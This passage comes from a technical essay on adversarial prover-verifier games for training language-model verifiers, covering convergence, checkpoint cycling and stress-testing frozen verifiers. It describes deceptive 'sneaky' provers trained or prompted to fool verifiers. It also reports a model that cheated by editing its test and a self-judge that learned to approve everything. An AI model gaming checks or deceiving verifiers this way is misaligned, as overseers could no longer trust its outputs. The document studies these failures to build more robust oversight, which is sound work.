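| Without entropy regularisation | 80.9% |
| Without optimistic updates | 79.2% |
| Without either | 78.4% |

Removing the optimistic updates from the full method lowers accuracy by 6.0 points, but by only 2.5 points if the entropy bonus has already been removed. The benefits of the two therefore overlap, perhaps because both reduce the same instability. The comparison does not include repeated runs, so we cannot tell how much these figures would vary between runs.

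It is still plausible that optimism helped, even though the players took turns of five updates. In the game xy, the optimistic correction acts only on the first of a player's five steps, because the opponent is fixed during the turn, but that correction reflects the opponent's whole previous turn. If each player keeps its stored gradient through the other's turn and h = 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium falls by about 10% per round, whereas plain steps in the same turns would circle forever. Real training is much noisier. Juneja and colleagues used batches of four, so the difference between two successive gradients depends on which examples were in each batch as well as on what the opponent did.

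The paper also states a theorem that optimistic updates converge exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium. The proof assumes that penalising each player makes the game strongly monotone, which does not follow in a general-sum game, as an earlier section showed. The rewards are closer to zero-sum than the term "general-sum" suggests. On wrong steps, the reward model's reward is always 1 minus twice the generator's, so halving the reward model's reward would make this part of the game zero-sum up to a constant. This relation does not hold on correct steps, because the generator loses 1 whatever the reward model outputs.

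A larger problem is that the theorem covers policies, not the networks' weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying they do not claim to find the equilibrium.

Even if the theorem applied, its guarantee would be weak at the paper's settings. Under a typical bound for a strongly monotone game, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ημ per step. With the paper's learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and regularisation totalling 0.02, that is a reduction of about 0.01% over 5,000 steps. The networks' behaviour can change much faster than this, since small changes in weights can have large effects, but the bound does not describe those changes.

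Solver accuracy does not measure convergence or worst-case robustness either. Nobody had trained the solvers to fool this reward model, so a high score shows that it catches the mistakes solvers ordinarily make. Its agreement with human labels, which was also higher than the alternatives', has the same limits.

The closest thing to an attack in the paper is an experiment that used the finished reward model to train a solver. The solver's accuracy on one benchmark rose to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when it trained on final answers alone. If the reward model had been very easy to exploit, the solver might have learned to get high scores from it with bad reasoning. However, the solver was also rewarded for correct final answers, which discouraged many of the exploits that a deceptive prover would look for.

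The paper's examples of failure suggest that such exploits exist. The reward model repeatedly accepted steps that used a theorem without checking its conditions, such as applying a test for alternating series to a series whose signs do not alternate from term to term. Juneja and colleagues think the generator was too weak to produce this kind of error, so the reward model never learned to catch it. Enlarging the generator also improved results more than enlarging the reward model did. Both observations suggest that a stronger prover could fool the final reward model more often than the generator it trained against did.

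### Choosing a checkpoint in recent experiments

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) also retrains its models from the same starting point in every round, but it weights past provers differently. Round i's share of the verifier's data is proportional to 2^i, so the latest round always supplies just over half. By round 8, the prover from round 1 supplies only 0.4%. In the checking game, this weighting would keep the average prover from converging even if training continued forever. If the provers alternate between always planting A and always planting B, the weighted average plants the latest flaw about two-thirds of the time.

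The order of play also reverses the one Kirchner and colleagues used. The verifier trains last in each round, so no prover trains against the final verifier. The paper reports that the sneaky prover needed more steps to find convincing arguments in round 2 than in round 1. Its experiment ran for eight rounds, but it shows these training curves only for the first two, so it is unclear whether the eighth verifier was more robust than the third or the seventh.

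The same paper reproduced the ordinary prover-verifier game and stopped at round 4, when the sneaky prover could not match the helpful prover's score in eight passes through the data. The verifier may have become robust, or the prover may have been too weak. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because training the sneaky provers in these experiments changed only a very small set of added weights. Training a larger attacker against the same verifier would help show which explanation is right.

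A similar question of timing arises when a discriminator trains alongside a language model. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for answers that passed an automatic test and that a discriminator misclassified as demonstrations. In one task, the model could cheat by editing the test. Cheating rose around step 30, then fell back to almost nothing. They suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise cheating once it became common.

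A discriminator saved just before that burst might therefore have accepted answers a later one would have rejected. One burst is not evidence of a cycle, and the later checkpoint seems to be better here. In a separate story-writing task, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues say they reduced this kind of instability but did not eliminate it.

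A verifier can also get worse late in training without any opponent, so a decline doesn't by itself show that the players are cycling. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to both write answers and judge them. In a version without safeguards, the measured reward rose while accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, because the model had learned to approve almost everything. Cycling cannot explain this decline, since there was only one player. Adding examples with known labels to the judge's training and penalizing indiscriminate approval helped to prevent it.

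### Testing a frozen verifier

The most direct test is to freeze the final verifier and train a new prover against it. Anil and colleagues proposed such a test because a verifier's accuracy during training can be misleading. The verifier may have learned to recognise a habit of its current prover that is unrelated to whether the argument is valid. A prover that keeps training against a frozen verifier can drop the habit without the verifier adapting.

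In one form of the attack, the prover continued to train. In the other, the researchers optimised each message separately to make the verifier accept it, which is a stronger attack because it can exploit weaknesses that appear only on particular problems. They tried both on the bit-guessing game and on an image task in which the verifier could see only part of a picture and the prover suggested where to look.

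Verifiers trained in the adversarial game accepted every true claim, and at least 99% of the claims they accepted were true under both attacks. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover had a precision of zero. These are small tasks in which a sound verifier exists, and Anil and colleagues caution that there may be hard-to-find false proofs. They also warn against deploying such systems before confirming that training has reached an equilibrium.

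For a language-model verifier, the developer should start some new provers from the original model and others from the last prover of the run, because the last prover may be stuck with a strategy that worked against an earlier verifier. The new provers should be at least as capable as any prover the verifier will face in use, and they should train until the fooled rate on held-out problems stops rising. The highest rate any of them reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case fooled rate. The developer should also check how often the verifier accepts correct solutions, because a verifier that rejects everything has a fooled rate of zero.

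Prompting a prover to deceive is an easier but weaker attack. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* used it in a stress test, with only 198 runs for each of two strategies. The higher of the two fooled rates was 9.1%, but sampling error alone makes that compatible with a true rate of roughly 6% to 14%. The test also counted a run as a rejection if the prover's response repeatedly failed to parse. This happened in three runs with the simpler strategy and one with the other, so it could have hidden only a few successful attacks, but such failures could matter more when comparing checkpoints with similar rates.

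Replaying all the saved provers against the final verifier requires no new training. The developer should report a separate fooled rate for each prover, because an average can hide a complete failure. If two past provers always plant A and one always plants B, a verifier that looks only for A is fooled one-third of the time on average, even though the third prover fools it every time.

Replay also underestimates the worst case. On the circle of radius 0.4, no past prover leaned further than 0.4 towards either flaw. Against the worst verifier on the circle, the most successful past prover has a fooled rate of 82%, while a new prover could reach 90%.

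Comparing the two tests helps locate the problem. If old provers fool the final verifier but did not fool earlier ones, the verifier has lost an ability, and the players may be cycling. Keeping more old solutions in the data or using a mixture of the saved verifiers may help. If the verifier catches every old prover but a new one fools it, training probably never covered the flaw the new prover found. Averaging over past verifiers would not help much then, because none of them had learned to detect that flaw either.

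To see whether the final checkpoint is typical, the developer can attack many checkpoints the same way and plot the worst-case rate over training. If the rate falls and stays low, that is good evidence that the final verifier's quality is not due to a lucky stopping time. In the circling run, the plot would instead peak about every 31 steps.

Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss such a swing. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 63 steps, the players go once round the circle between saves and end up only about one degree past where they started. Ten successive checkpoints would look nearly the same, so training would seem to have converged. Saving at irregular intervals avoids this problem.

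The plot can also help the developer find a better verifier than the final one. On the circle, ten checkpoints drawn at random have a 56% chance of including at least one with a worst-case rate below 55%. But the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate may have it only because the provers attacking it did worst, so the developer should train a new set of provers against it before relying on that rate.
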